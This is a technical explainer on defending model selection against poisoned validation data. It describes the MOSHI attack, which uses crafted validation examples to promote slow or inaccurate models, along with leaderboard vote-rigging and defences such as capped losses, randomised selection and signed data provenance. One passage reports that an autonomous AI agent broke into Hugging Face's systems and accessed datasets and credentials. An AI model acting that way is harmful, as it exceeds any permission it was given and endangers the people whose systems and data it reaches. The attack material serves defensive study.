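# Defending model selection against poisoned validation data

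## Model selection and how a poisoned validation set misleads it

Model selection is the step in machine learning where a developer who has trained several models for one task picks one to deploy. Developers usually choose by comparing the models on a validation set, which consists of labelled examples kept out of training. Anyone who can alter those examples can influence the choice without touching the models. Developers can respond by controlling where the examples come from, keeping a small set that they have verified, removing suspicious examples, or using a selection rule whose result a few bad examples cannot change. Most of the evidence for these defences comes from related problems, such as protecting training data and the statistics of outliers. The first published attack aimed only at validation data dates from 2025, and the paper describing it reports no tests of defences against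 it.

### How developers choose among models

A developer normally divides the labelled data into three parts: a training set to fit each model's parameters (such as the weights of a neural network), a validation set to compare the resulting models, and a test set to estimate how well the chosen model will do on new data. *Cross-validation*, a chapter in the user guide for the Python library scikit-learn, explains that some data must stay out of training because a model that merely repeated the labels of examples it had seen would score perfectly on them but predict nothing useful about others. Comparing models on the test set causes a milder form of this problem. After enough comparisons, the developer has tuned the model to that set, and the score no longer measures performance on new data.

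The models under comparison often differ only in their hyperparameters, which are settings that the developer fixes before training, such as the number of layers or the learning rate (the size of the steps in which training adjusts the weights). Each trained model or setting being compared is a candidate, and the selection rule is the procedure for using validation results to choose one. The ordinary rule is to choose the candidate with the lowest average loss, where loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. Under 0-1 loss, a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right answer has a loss of 0, so the average is the error rate. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded label. It has no upper limit, so a single example can greatly raise a model's average loss if the model gave the recorded label a probability close to zero.

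In hold-out validation, the developer trains every candidate on the same training set and scores it on one fixed validation set. In k-fold cross-validation, the developer splits the data into k parts, trains each candidate k times, leaving out a different part each time, and averages the scores on the left-out parts. Early stopping selects among versions of a model within a single training run. The developer measures the validation loss at intervals and keeps the version with the lowest loss. *Early Stopping without a Validation Set* (2017) describes this as arguably the gold standard for deciding when to stop, but warns that the loss measured on a small validation set has a large random error, which can cause training to stop at the wrong time.

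Suppose a developer trains image classifiers with two, five and ten layers and scores them on 1,000 validation images. The two-layer network gets 90 wrong, the five-layer network 60 and the ten-layer network 75, so the developer deploys the one with five layers. Now suppose someone relabels a handful of well-chosen images before the scoring, and the ten-layer network scores best. Its error rate on clean data is still 7.5%, compared with 6.0% for the five-layer network. The regret is how much worse the chosen candidate is, on clean data, than the best candidate available, which here is 1.5 percentage points. The ten-layer network will probably also run more slowly and use more power, and a regret measured in error rates doesn't include either.

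### Label errors, outliers and attackers

Contamination here means bad examples in a dataset, whether caused by an attack, an error or a fault. (Elsewhere in machine learning, the word often refers to test data leaking into training data.) The cause matters because it determines whether the bad examples favor one candidate over another.

Ordinary labelling mistakes are common. The evidence comes mostly from public benchmarks, which people use to rank models much as a developer uses a validation set. *SALUS* (2026) audited BIRD and Spider, two benchmarks for translating questions into database queries, and estimated that about 37% of tasks in BIRD's November 2025 update and 27% of those in Spider contain annotation errors. On BIRD, its analysis could not reliably rank two systems whose accuracies were within 5.09% of each other. Label errors also persist. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item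 Response Theory*, Land (2026) traces how publishers freeze labels at release and later benchmarks copy them, including the mistakes.

Studies differ on how much labelling mistakes change a ranking. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) found only a weak correlation between the rankings of database-query systems before and after a set of development tasks was corrected. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found much less movement in image recognition. Accepting the correct labels raised the best of 103 models from 62.5% to 70.5% on part of ImageNet-Hard, a collection of difficult images, but the old and new rankings on that benchmark agreed closely, with a Kendall's tau of 0.90 (1 means identical order). An earlier study of 34 image models, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), fits both results. Removing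 the mislabelled images didn't change the overall ranking, but on those images alone, the original and corrected labels produced drastically different rankings. Mistakes made without regard to the candidates mostly lower everyone's score, but they can lead to the wrong choice when they are very numerous or the leading candidates are close.

A single stray outlier, an example that does not follow the distribution of the rest, can distort model selection if the loss has no upper limit. Statisticians met this problem in regression, where the usual loss is the square of the prediction error. An example that every candidate misses by about 100 units adds about 10,000 to each candidate's total loss, as much as 10,000 examples missed by one unit, so small differences in how the candidates treat that example can decide which one is selected. Leung, in *Cross-validation in nonparametric regression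 with outliers*, showed that such extreme errors unduly influence standard cross-validation when it chooses how much to smooth a curve. According to *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009), Härdle had already demonstrated the failure in 1984. Unlike a poisoned example, however, a stray outlier favours one candidate over another only by chance.

Poisoning is the deliberate insertion or alteration of examples to change the outcome, and the poisoning rate is the share of the dataset that the attacker controls. Random mistakes favor one candidate only by chance, but an attacker who knows the candidates can choose or construct examples on which they behave differently, so that every example favors the same one. Far fewer bad examples may then be enough to change which candidate is selected.

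Researchers long assumed that attackers could not poison the validation set. In *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023), the attacker corrupts the training data while the developer tunes hyperparameters on a trusted validation set. *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* (2022) examines early stopping as a defence against poisoned training data. A developer who keeps the version with the best validation accuracy may stop before the poison takes full effect, but only if the validation examples are sound.

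### Who could tamper with validation data

In *Model Selection Hijacking Adversarial Attack*, presented at the European Symposium on Artificial Neural Networks (ESANN) in April 2026, Pajola, Petrucci and colleagues point to companies that train models as a service, often using validation data that the client supplies. A client has little reason to spoil a model that only the client will use. The motive is stronger if the provider pays the running costs, or if the model will serve other people as well. The provider could also be the attacker, steering clients towards models that consume more energy and then billing them for it. A dishonest provider could cheat in cruder ways, but tampering with the validation set leaves nothing wrong in the training code or the trained models for an inspector to find.

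Whoever maintains a popular dataset can affect more projects. Sites such as Kaggle and Hugging Face host datasets already divided into training, validation and test parts, and Pajola and colleagues note that hundreds of projects may reuse the same division. An intruder who breaks into the host could affect just as many. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an autonomous AI agent system broke in that July, acting on its own from start to finish, and accessed some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with its public datasets.

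Crowd workers, who are paid small sums online to label examples, each control less of the data but are hard to vet. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a survey, distinguishes spammers, who answer at random, from adversaries, who answer wrongly on purpose. Adversaries who collude are especially difficult to handle because many methods for combining labels assume that workers err independently. In *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of opinion on Reddit, several of the most prolific workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk were not trying to influence model selection but labelled posts without reading them, despite the usual entry requirements of a 98% approval rate and at least 1,000 completed tasks.

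People have a motive to rig model rankings, and crowd-supplied data can let them do it. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by the votes of users who compare two anonymous answers. In simulations on about 1.7 million past votes, *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found that a few hundred dishonest votes could raise a chosen model's rank.

### The MOSHI attack

The main demonstration on an actual validation set is MOSHI ("model selection hijacking"). *Moshi Moshi?* (2025) gives the full account, and the paper by Pajola and colleagues is a shorter version. The attacker chooses a property that the deployed model should have, such as slowness, and replaces some or all of the validation examples with artificial ones. On these examples, candidates without the property have a high loss and candidates with it have a lower one. The developer's selection rule is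 unchanged and still picks the candidate with the lowest validation loss, which now tends to be one with the property. The attacker doesn't change the training data, the code or the candidates. The selected model is an ordinary one trained on clean data, so searching its weights for hidden defects would find nothing.

The experiments covered four such properties: poor generalisation (a high loss on the original, clean validation set), latency (the time a model took to process a batch of inputs), energy use (estimated by a simulator of specialised hardware), and the number of non-zero activations inside the network. The activation count served as a substitute measure of energy because the simulator could not handle the speech models.

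The researchers attacked grids of candidate networks for three classification tasks. The grid for MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, held 180 simple networks with one to ten layers, three widths and six learning rates. The grid for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, held 42 networks of a more elaborate design called DenseNet. The grid for Speech Commands, a set of one-second recordings of spoken words, held 16 convolutional networks. The researchers attacked each full grid and also smaller sets within it, such as the 30 MNIST networks that shared a learning rate. They replaced the whole validation set in one series of tests and between 10% and 100% of it in another. A "white-box" attacker had the trained candidates, while a "black-box" attacker knew only which designs the developer would compare and trained substitutes.

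*Moshi Moshi?* scores each attack by how far it moved the chosen property towards the worst value available. Write *E* for the value of the property, say latency. The effectiveness score is

The ratio (*E* of the model chosen after the attack − *E* of the model chosen honestly) ÷ (highest *E* among the candidates − *E* of the model chosen honestly) gives the change in *E* caused by the attack as a fraction of the largest possible increase.

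If the honest choice takes 4 milliseconds, the slowest candidate takes 12, and the model chosen after the attack takes 10, the score is 6/8, or 0.75. A score of 1 means the attacker got the worst candidate, a score of 0 means nothing changed, and a negative score means the attack backfired. Negative scores have no lower limit. If the honest choice took 11 milliseconds and the model chosen after the attack took 4, with the slowest candidate still at 12, the score would be −7. The success rate is the share of attacks with a score above 0, however small the gain.

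The reported average success rate of 75.42% is the unweighted mean of 66 table entries, all for full replacement of the validation set. An entry covering one set of candidates therefore counts as much as an entry covering 18. Counting individual attacks instead gives a success rate of 83% (260 of 314). This rate varies widely by dataset, with 190 of 200 attacks succeeding on MNIST, 48 of 72 on CIFAR-10 and 22 of 42 on Speech Commands. The attacks are also not independent, since the smaller candidate sets come from the same grids.

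Generalisation accounts for 81 of the successes, in 82 attempts, but success on this property is almost automatic. The honest choice is by definition the candidate with the lowest loss on the clean validation set, so the attack succeeds whenever any other candidate is selected. A validation set of pure noise would often have the same effect, and the experiments included no such baseline. Latency and activations on Speech Commands are a harder test, and there the attack succeeded in 8 of 28 attempts.

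The effect sizes vary even more. The table shows each property's value for the model chosen after the attack, divided by its value for the honest choice, with the white-box ratio first and the black-box ratio second. All results use the full grids and replace the whole validation set. A ratio above 1 means the attacker gained, and a ratio below 1 means the attack backfired.

| Property | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Speech Commands |
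|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on clean data | 21.27 / 21.27 | 1.12 / 1.18 | 4.14 / 2.32 |
| Latency | 3.82 / 3.82 | 0.77 / 1.00 | 0.80 / 0.80 |
| Energy | 1.24 / 1.24 | 1.01 / 1.01 | not measured |
| Non-zero activations | 6.29 / 6.29 | 1.03 / 1.03 | 0.63 / 0.81 |

On MNIST, the poisoned validation set led to a model with 21 times the loss or nearly four times the latency. On CIFAR-10, the loss rose by 12%, and the white-box attack meant to select a slow model selected one 23% faster than the model chosen with clean data. The abstract of *Moshi Moshi?* reports an average latency increase of 83.33%, which is the mean of the six latency ratios. Both MNIST ratios are 3.82, and none of the other four shows a slowdown of more than about 0.1%. The abstract also reports an energy increase of up to 105.85%, which matches the mean of the energy and activation ratios combined, but the largest increase in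 energy alone was 24%. The MNIST grid was the biggest and had the widest range of depths and learning rates, so an attacker had more bad candidates to promote. A developer who compares only reasonable candidates with similar latency and energy use limits the harm a poisoned validation set can do.

It is also unclear how easily the attack can be detected. *Moshi Moshi?* reports that on MNIST the attacks all led to the same model. If so, the model chosen for slowness is also the one with 21 times the loss, and a check on an untouched test set could expose it. Yet Pajola and colleagues report a negligible effect on classification performance except where the attack aimed for poor generalisation. Both statements can be true only if the loss rose without much change in accuracy. A slow model that is just as accurate would pass any accuracy test, so only measuring its speed would reveal it.

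Replacing the entire validation set is an extreme assumption, so the tests with partial replacement matter more in practice. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, replacing everything had no clear advantage, which suggests that replacing a smaller share may be enough. On Speech Commands, the scores varied erratically, and the average for activations was well below zero. The number of bad examples a choice can withstand depends on the gap between the candidates and on the loss, and simple arithmetic can often determine it without an experiment.

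The weaker attacker is called "black-box" but still knows the training data, can read and change the validation data, and knows the range of designs under comparison. Pajola and colleagues describe an attack "without any access to training data" in their abstract, but in the longer paper they state that both attackers know the training set and only lack the ability to alter it. A crowd worker who sees only a few examples at a time knows far less.

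The artificial examples bear little or no resemblance to real digits, photographs or recordings, so anyone who looked at them would notice. Pajola and colleagues suggest that an automatic detector of abnormal inputs might also catch them, but they did not try one, and they expect that later attacks could produce more natural examples. They tested only one selection rule, the lowest average loss under hold-out validation, and leave cross-validation to future work. The attack would have to change for cross-validation because every example is used for training at some point, so an attacker who altered examples before the data was split would also poison the training.

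### Later work

As of December 2026, there appear to be no further attacks on validation sets and no defences designed for them. The closest work is on leaderboards. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Certified Corruption Budgets*, attach a number to each claim that one model beats another. With high probability, say 95%, the claim is right unless more than that number of records were corrupt.

The method measures the evidence that model A is better than model B by the wealth of an imaginary gambler. The gambler starts with one unit and bets, for example, a tenth of the current wealth on A in every comparison, so a win multiplies the wealth by 1.1 and a loss multiplies it by 0.9. If A is no better than B and all the records are genuine, the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching the threshold of 20. Suppose it reaches 440,000, which is 22,000 times the threshold. Each forged win multiplies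 the wealth by only 1.1, and 104 of them multiply it by less than 22,000, so the conclusion that A is better withstands 104 forged records. Changing a genuine loss into a win replaces a factor of 0.9 with 1.1, which multiplies the wealth by about 1.22, so the conclusion withstands only 49 such changes. The actual procedure combines 14 gamblers with different stakes.

Khosravi and Huo found that, on 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes, the order of clearly separated models withstood about 2,000 forged votes. They did not try their method on a validation set, but one would fit the same format, since on each example one of two candidates does better or they tie. The method was less successful with close contests. When they made claims about all pairs of models at once on five current benchmarks, it could not certify the order of the top two on any of them, even with no corrupt records. A developer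 choosing between two nearly equal candidates would often be unable to certify which is better.

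## How many bad examples it takes to change the choice

Before adopting any defence, a developer can work out how vulnerable a choice is to poisoning from the candidates' predictions on the validation set and an estimate of how many examples an attacker could control. If reversing the choice would take 200 bad examples and the only suspected supplier provided 50, that supplier cannot reverse it.

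### Counting wrong answers

Suppose the validation set has *n* examples and an attacker replaces *k* of them. Under 0-1 loss, each replacement changes a candidate's number of wrong answers by at most one, so no error rate moves by more than *k*/*n*. The tampering can make the chosen candidate look better than it is by at most *k*/*n*, and it can make the best candidate look worse than it is by at most *k*/*n*. The chosen candidate scored at least as well as the best one on the poisoned set, so on the original clean set it can be worse by at most the sum of the two:

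Regret on the original clean set ≤ 2*k*/*n*

At a poisoning rate of 1%, the regret is therefore at most 2 percentage points. The number of candidates makes no difference, because the same limit applies to every candidate's error rate.

Two candidates keep their order after an attacker replaces *k* validation examples if their gap in correct answers exceeds 2*k*. The most damaging replacement removes an example that only the leader gets right and inserts one that only the rival gets right, which narrows the gap by two. An attacker who can only add examples, or only delete them, narrows the gap by at most one each time, so the gap need only exceed *k*.

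The table shows the most an attacker can achieve when candidate A gets 920 of 1,000 validation examples right and candidate B gets 900.

| Tampering | A right | B right | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 920 | 900 | A |
| 9 examples replaced | 911 | 909 | A |
| 10 examples replaced | 910 | 910 | tie |
| 11 examples replaced | 909 | 911 | B |
| 20 examples added | 920 | 920 | tie |
| 21 examples added | 920 | 921 | B |

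The attacker doesn't have to forge any images or recordings to do this. Since A leads by 20, A must get right at least 20 examples that B gets wrong, and changing the labels of 11 of them to B's answers is enough to put B ahead.

The developer sees the validation set only after any tampering, but the argument also works in reverse. If A leads by more than 2*k* on the set they have, and at most *k* of its examples are replacements, then A also led on the clean set. To find the minimum number of replacements an attacker would need, the developer can take each candidate the attacker might want to promote, halve its gap to the leader, round down and add one. Promoting a slow network that is 100 correct answers behind takes at least 51 replacements. It may take more, because the network must also overtake every candidate in between.

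These limits assume that the validation data played no part in producing the candidates. K-fold cross-validation breaks this assumption because it also trains on every example. Some tuning programs use early validation results to decide which settings to try next, and an attacker could steer such a search away from good settings. The regret among the trained candidates would still be at most 2*k*/*n*, but better candidates might never be trained. The limit also applies only to error rates on the clean validation set. Error rates on new data will differ from these by sampling error, which needs a separate allowance.

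### Why log loss has no such limit

Suppose A's average log loss on 1,000 examples is 0.01 lower than B's, so its total loss is 10 lower. An attacker adds one example with a label to which A gave a probability of 0.000000001 and B gave 0.1. A's loss on it is 20.7 and B's is 2.3. The difference of 18.4 is nearly twice A's total lead, so B now leads by about 0.008 on average.

Under log loss, a wrong label increases a confident model's loss far more than a less confident model's, even when the confident model's prediction is correct, because the confident model gives tiny probabilities to every label except the one it predicts. Careless labelling can therefore favour less confident candidates even without an attacker.

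The remedy is to use a loss with an upper limit. Accuracy is the simplest choice, but a developer who wants to account for the probabilities can cap the log loss by, for instance, treating every probability below 0.01 as 0.01. No example's loss then exceeds 4.6, and the regret, measured in capped loss, is at most 2*k* × 4.6/*n*. If A's total lead is still 10 after capping, an attacker must add at least three examples to overturn it. However, the capped loss is the same whether a model gave the correct label a 1% chance or practically none.

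Leaderboards provide similar evidence. Oh (2026), in *Position*, examined a forecasting benchmark that scores 14 models on 72 datasets by both average absolute error and average squared error. Neither measure has an upper limit, but squaring makes large errors count for much more. For each pair of models, Oh calculated the breakdown point, which is the smallest share of the datasets whose removal reverses the order. Removing at most a fifth of the datasets could reverse the order of 57% of pairs under absolute error and 75% under squared error.

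The developer in the MOSHI experiments selected by validation loss, and nobody has tested whether selecting by accuracy would have resisted the attack. Selecting by accuracy would at least have limited each artificial example to one wrong answer per candidate. But the lowest poisoning rate in *Moshi Moshi?* was 10%, at which 2*k*/*n* is already 20 percentage points, so even at that rate switching to accuracy would guarantee little.

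### How easily rankings change in practice

For 0-1 loss, the gap in correct answers alone determines how many deletions a lead can withstand. For other scores, the developer subtracts the leader's loss from the rival's on each example, sorts the differences, and removes the examples that most favour the leader until the lead disappears. The number removed shows how much the lead depends on a few examples. A high number does not protect against insertions under log loss, where one added label may be enough to change the choice.

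Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, did a similar calculation for Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by their Bradley–Terry scores. The difference between two models' scores predicts how often one will beat the other. Removing a vote changes all the scores, and trying every combination of votes would take far too long, so Huang and colleagues estimated each vote's effect on the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ranking exactly. Any reversal the method finds is real, but it can miss others. The analysis took less than three minutes on a laptop-class processor for about 50,000 votes.

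Removing 2 of 57,477 votes changed the top model on Chatbot Arena from one version of GPT-4 to another. In those two votes, the second-place version had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have a large influence on a Bradley–Terry ranking because each result moves the scores in proportion to how unexpected it was. The version that moved up had taken part in more comparisons than any other model, so a shortage of data doesn't explain why the ranking changed so easily.

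The rankings from MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully designed questions, were much harder to change. Changing the top model required removing 92 of 3,355 human judgements, or 2.7%. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because MT-bench uses expert judges and better questions. But MT-bench compared only six models, and a ranking with fewer models may have wider gaps between them.

These figures describe the worst possible removal, which someone can identify only after seeing all the votes. Untargeted bad votes affect rankings much less. Huang and colleagues cite a case study in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places. Lifting a model a long way also takes many votes. In simulations from *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, adding 20,000 votes raised the chosen model by about four places on average when the attacker rigged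 only comparisons that included it, and by about ten when the attacker rigged other comparisons too.

Oh compared the top models on ten leaderboards that average scores over several datasets, subjects or other parts. A model that led narrowly but won on most parts tended to keep its place, while a model with a bigger lead could lose it if the lead came from a few unusual datasets. Adding more material of the same kind didn't make the comparisons less fragile. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 57 subjects, the share of fragile comparisons was about the same with 7 subjects as with all 57. The comparisons among the ten best models were the most fragile.

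The number of parts an attacker must control also depends on how the developer combines them. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) treated each benchmark task as a voter and each model as a candidate. They assumed that a cheating developer could get a perfect score on any task by training on its questions, and calculated the fewest tasks needed to reach first place. When models are ranked by average score, the developer does best to target the tasks where its model has the most room to improve, and a typical model needed 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects. When models were ranked by the share of rivals they beat on each task, it needed 44 or 45, because a perfect score can only move the model up to first place on that task, however badly it did before.

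The same reasoning applies to a developer who scores candidates separately on each supplier's validation examples. However, a drawback of ranking candidates by the share of rivals they beat is that the result depends on which other candidates are compared. According to Gordienko and colleagues, this was one reason HELM, a widely used evaluation project, chose average scores for a new leaderboard in 2025.

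### Choosing among candidates too close to separate

When the gap between two candidates is smaller than the margin, the validation set can't show which is better, even if nobody has tampered with it. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) reports tests of language models on multiple-choice questions under 26 reasonable configurations of the evaluation software. Neighbouring models on the leaderboard tied on every question they answered consistently, and the gaps between them came from the questions they were least sure about.

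The developer can stop trying to separate such candidates by accuracy and choose among them on other grounds:

1. Before scoring, decide how many replaced examples, *k*, to guard against, and choose a second criterion that the validation data cannot alter, such as the size of the model or its speed.
2. Score the candidates by accuracy and note the highest number of correct answers.
3. List every candidate within 2*k* correct answers of the highest, plus an allowance for sampling error.
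4. Choose the candidate on the list that does best on the second criterion.

The third step resembles the one-standard-error rule that Breiman, Friedman, Olshen and Stone proposed in *Classification and Regression Trees* (1984). Their rule chooses the simplest model whose estimated error is within one standard error of the lowest, where the standard error is the typical size of the random error in the estimate. This margin only allows for chance, so the defender has to add the 2*k* to allow for tampering. The rule also needs a bounded loss, because under log loss one extreme example can inflate the standard error.

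In the example above, A has 920 correct answers out of 1,000, with a standard error of about 0.86 percentage points, or 8.6 answers. A developer who wants to guard against ten replacements subtracts 20 answers for tampering and 8.6 for chance, and lists every candidate with at least 892 correct answers. B, with 900, is on the list, and the developer chooses it if it is faster.

This procedure limits attacks on latency and energy use because the top score alone doesn't decide which model is chosen. With at most *k* replacements, the candidate that was most accurate on the clean set can't fall more than 2*k* answers behind the leader, so it is always on the list. If speed is the second criterion, the chosen model is at least as fast as that candidate, though an attack can still remove an even faster one from the list. Energy use gets the same protection only if the second criterion includes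 it.

This procedure gives a weaker guarantee on accuracy than the plain rule. An attacker can help a fast but poor candidate onto the list, and the regret can then reach 4*k*/*n* plus the allowance for chance. In the example, that is about 4.9 percentage points, compared with 2 for the plain rule. Even without an attacker, the developer may lose as much as 2.9 points by choosing a faster candidate. The procedure suits cases where only a small number of examples could be bad. If an attacker might have replaced 10% of the set, the margin is 200 answers out of 1,000, and almost any usable candidate would be on the list.

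No one has tried the procedure against MOSHI. If the slow models that MOSHI promotes are as accurate as Pajola and colleagues report, the procedure should include them on the list but then choose a faster model.

The developer should measure speed on the hardware that will run the model, using inputs from a source the attacker can't reach. *Moshi Moshi?* describes an earlier attack, sponge examples, which uses inputs constructed to slow a network down or increase its energy use. If the developer timed the candidates on the validation set, an attacker might use such inputs to make a fast candidate look slow. Model size doesn't depend on any input, so it can't be manipulated this way, but it is only a rough guide to speed.

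### Choosing at random

No deterministic rule can guarantee a regret below 2*k*/*n*. For example, two candidates might disagree on 20 of 1,000 examples. In one case, A is right on all 20 and the attacker relabels ten of them in B's favour. In the other, B is right on all 20 and the attacker relabels the other ten in A's favour. The poisoned sets are identical, so the rule picks the same candidate both times, and in one case that candidate gets 20 fewer answers right than the other would. Choosing by coin toss reduces the expected regret to 10 answers, or *k*/*n*.

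Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, studies the general form of this problem, in which an attacker corrupts a share η of the data. Choosing the function with the lowest error gives an error of about 2η, and Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz proved in 2002 that no method with a deterministic result can guarantee less. Blanc shows that randomised predictions reduce the best achievable guarantee to 1.5η, or to η if the learner knows how the unlabelled inputs are distributed. Choosing at random among the given candidates isn't enough. Blanc's method for the 1.5η guarantee combines majority votes of up to seven functions, so a developer who used it would have to run several models for each prediction.

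A different kind of randomised choice comes from differential privacy, which protects the people whose records are in a dataset by limiting how much any one record can affect the result. Changing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, where ε is the privacy parameter and e is about 2.718. Changing *k* records can multiply it by at most e^(*k*ε). *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) points out that the bound for *k* records also gives a guarantee against poisoning with several examples.

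The exponential mechanism, which McSherry and Talwar introduced in 2007, makes a choice with this property. When the score is the number of correct answers, the mechanism selects each candidate with a probability proportional to

e^(ε × correct answers / 2)

A better candidate is more likely to be chosen, but this is never certain. The table gives the probability of choosing B, the worse candidate on clean data, when A has 920 correct answers and B has 900.

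| Selection rule | No tampering | 11 replaced | 20 replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Exponential mechanism, ε = 1 | under 0.01% | 73% | over 99.99% |
| Exponential mechanism, ε = 0.1 | 27% | 52% | 73% |

With ε at 0.1, replacing eleven examples can multiply B's chance of being chosen by at most e^1.1, or about 3, which would raise it from 27% to 81%. The actual worst case is 52%. With ε at 1, the limit is a factor of about 60,000, which gives no protection.

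With ε at 0.1, the developer chooses the worse model 27% of the time even without an attack, for an expected accuracy loss of 0.54 percentage points. The loss is much larger with more candidates. If A competed with 179 candidates that each had 900 correct answers, it would be chosen only 1.5% of the time, and the expected loss would be almost the full 2 points. Measured on the clean set, the plain rule loses nothing without an attack and at most 2 points with ten replacements.

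Changing ε does not remove this disadvantage. To limit the factor for *k* replacements to e, the developer must set ε to 1/*k*. The mechanism's standard guarantee is then that, 95% of the time, the chosen candidate is within 2*k* × (ln *m* + 3) correct answers of the best, where *m* is the number of candidates and ln is the natural logarithm. For 180 candidates, that is about eight times the plain rule's limit of 2*k*. The plain rule is therefore the better choice for a developer concerned only with the error rate. The mechanism may still be worth using if the harm is one the developer can't measure before deployment. Pajola and colleagues mention steering developers towards designs that leak more information, which could be such a harm.

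McKenna and Sheldon (2020), in *Permute-and-Flip*, describe a mechanism with the same privacy guarantee as the exponential mechanism. Its expected error is never higher and can be half as high. According to *The Permute-and-Flip Mechanism is Identical to Report-Noisy-Max with Exponential Noise* (2021), it can be run by adding a random number from an exponential distribution to each score and choosing the highest total. With ε at 0.1, the random numbers would average 20 correct answers, and the chance of choosing B on clean data would fall from 27% to 18%.

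The evidence that differential privacy resists poisoning comes from research on training. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, proved that an attacker must change at least (ln τ)/ε examples to multiply the expected payoff by a factor τ. If model selection uses an ε of 0.1, raising a candidate's chance of being selected from 1% to 50% therefore takes at least 40 changed examples. Ma and colleagues also attacked two kinds of differentially private training. Their attacks succeeded when they could alter enough examples, but did less damage than the theory allows. The protection may be stronger than the proof guarantees, or better attacks may exist.

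The proof holds even if the attacker knows everything except the random numbers that the learner draws. A developer who uses such a mechanism must therefore keep those numbers secret. The developer must also draw them only once, because repeating the draw until a preferred candidate wins would invalidate the guarantee.

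## Controlling where validation data come from

A developer must know who supplied each validation example, and who has been able to change it since, to estimate how many examples an attacker could have replaced. Records of this also let the developer detect any change made after approving the set, and remove all of a supplier's data if it seems to do harm. Detecting changes uses standard cryptography and is reliable, but it only covers tampering after approval. Removing a supplier's data can also catch examples that were bad on arrival, but it sometimes removes good data or misses bad data.

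### Six controls, in order

1. Record the source of each example, including who supplied it, who labelled it and every later change. *AI Data Security* (2025), a guide by the US National Security Agency (NSA) and partner agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, recommends a cryptographically signed ledger that people can add to but not rewrite.
2. Fix the split before outsiders can influence it. Suppose a supplier contributes 500 of 10,000 examples. If the developer draws 1,000 validation examples at random, about 50 will come from that supplier. If the developer always uses the newest 1,000, the supplier can send all 500 last and control half the validation set.
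3. Compute a cryptographic hash of the examples, their labels and the split. A hash function converts data of any size into a short string called a digest, and finding two different files with the same digest is practically impossible. Changing a single label changes the digest.
4. Sign the approved version. As *Modelstamp* (2026) points out, an attacker who can replace both a file and its unprotected digest leaves a pair that still matches. A digital signature prevents this because only the holder of a private key can produce it. The NSA and its partners recommend signature standards that resist quantum computers, and want whoever makes a later revision to sign it.
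5. Separate the people who supply data from those who approve it. If a supplier or labeller also holds the signing key, one dishonest person can insert bad examples and approve them.
6. Verify the signature and recompute the hash at every selection run, immediately before scoring. For training runs, the NSA and its partners advise stopping if the database fails its certificate check and then auditing it for changes. The same rule suits selection runs.

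If data are checked only when they arrive, an insider can alter them later. In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) cite an intern who sabotaged internal models at ByteDance, and recommend checking datasets and models before every use if possible. This takes little time for most validation sets. Hashing a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, several gigabytes of data, took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor. For very large datasets, they moved the work to graphics processors, which made it up to 180 times faster. One of the hash functions they use, lattice hashing, adds up the digests of the individual pieces of data. A developer who drops a supplier can therefore subtract that supplier's digests without hashing everything again, though someone must still approve and sign the new version.

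### VAMP and official guidance

Stokes, England and Kane, in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (2021), combine several of these controls in VAMP, a web service they built at Microsoft. The creator of a dataset writes and signs a manifest containing a description of the dataset and hashes of its data and labels. A certificate authority confirms the signer's identity. Before training, the developer checks the signatures and recomputes the hashes of both the training set and the validation set. A manifest can also link an original dataset to the training, validation and test sets made from it, so a later change to the split would be detectable.

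VAMP records each manifest, or its hash, in a public ledger that preserves the order of publication. A signature alone can't establish this order, because the signer's clock may be wrong or deliberately misset. The order matters because old versions keep their valid signatures. An attacker could restore last year's validation set, including wrong labels that the developer has since corrected, and it would pass a signature check. The developer should also check that the version is the latest one approved. Stokes and colleagues describe VAMP's design but report no experiments with attackers.

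Official advice is similar. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US standards agency NIST, recommends that providers of web-based datasets publish hashes and that users verify their downloads. This edition appears to be current. In March 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies from seven other countries updated their guidance on AI supply chains, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, adding advice to keep outside data on isolated systems until it has passed tests. The guidance also warns that comparing a model's live results with a reference dataset is invalid if someone has poisoned the reference data. These documents mostly concern training data and deployed models, so applying them to model selection requires a small inference.

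### What a valid signature can't show

A valid signature shows that the data have not changed since someone approved them, but not that they were correct at the time. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, in *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments* (2018), give an example in which a regulator places sensors around factories to learn how emissions affect air quality. Each sensor can sign its readings. A factory manager releases a harmful chemical beside the sensor on days when the air is expected to be good, so the readings show no link between the chemical and bad air, even though they are all genuine and validly signed.

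The controls protect against an intruder who alters a dataset on a hosting site or an employee who edits the approved copy. They don't stop a client who supplies poisoned validation data or a crowd worker who deliberately mislabels examples before approval. They also fail if the company running the selection is dishonest, since it could skip the check or sign a poisoned set.

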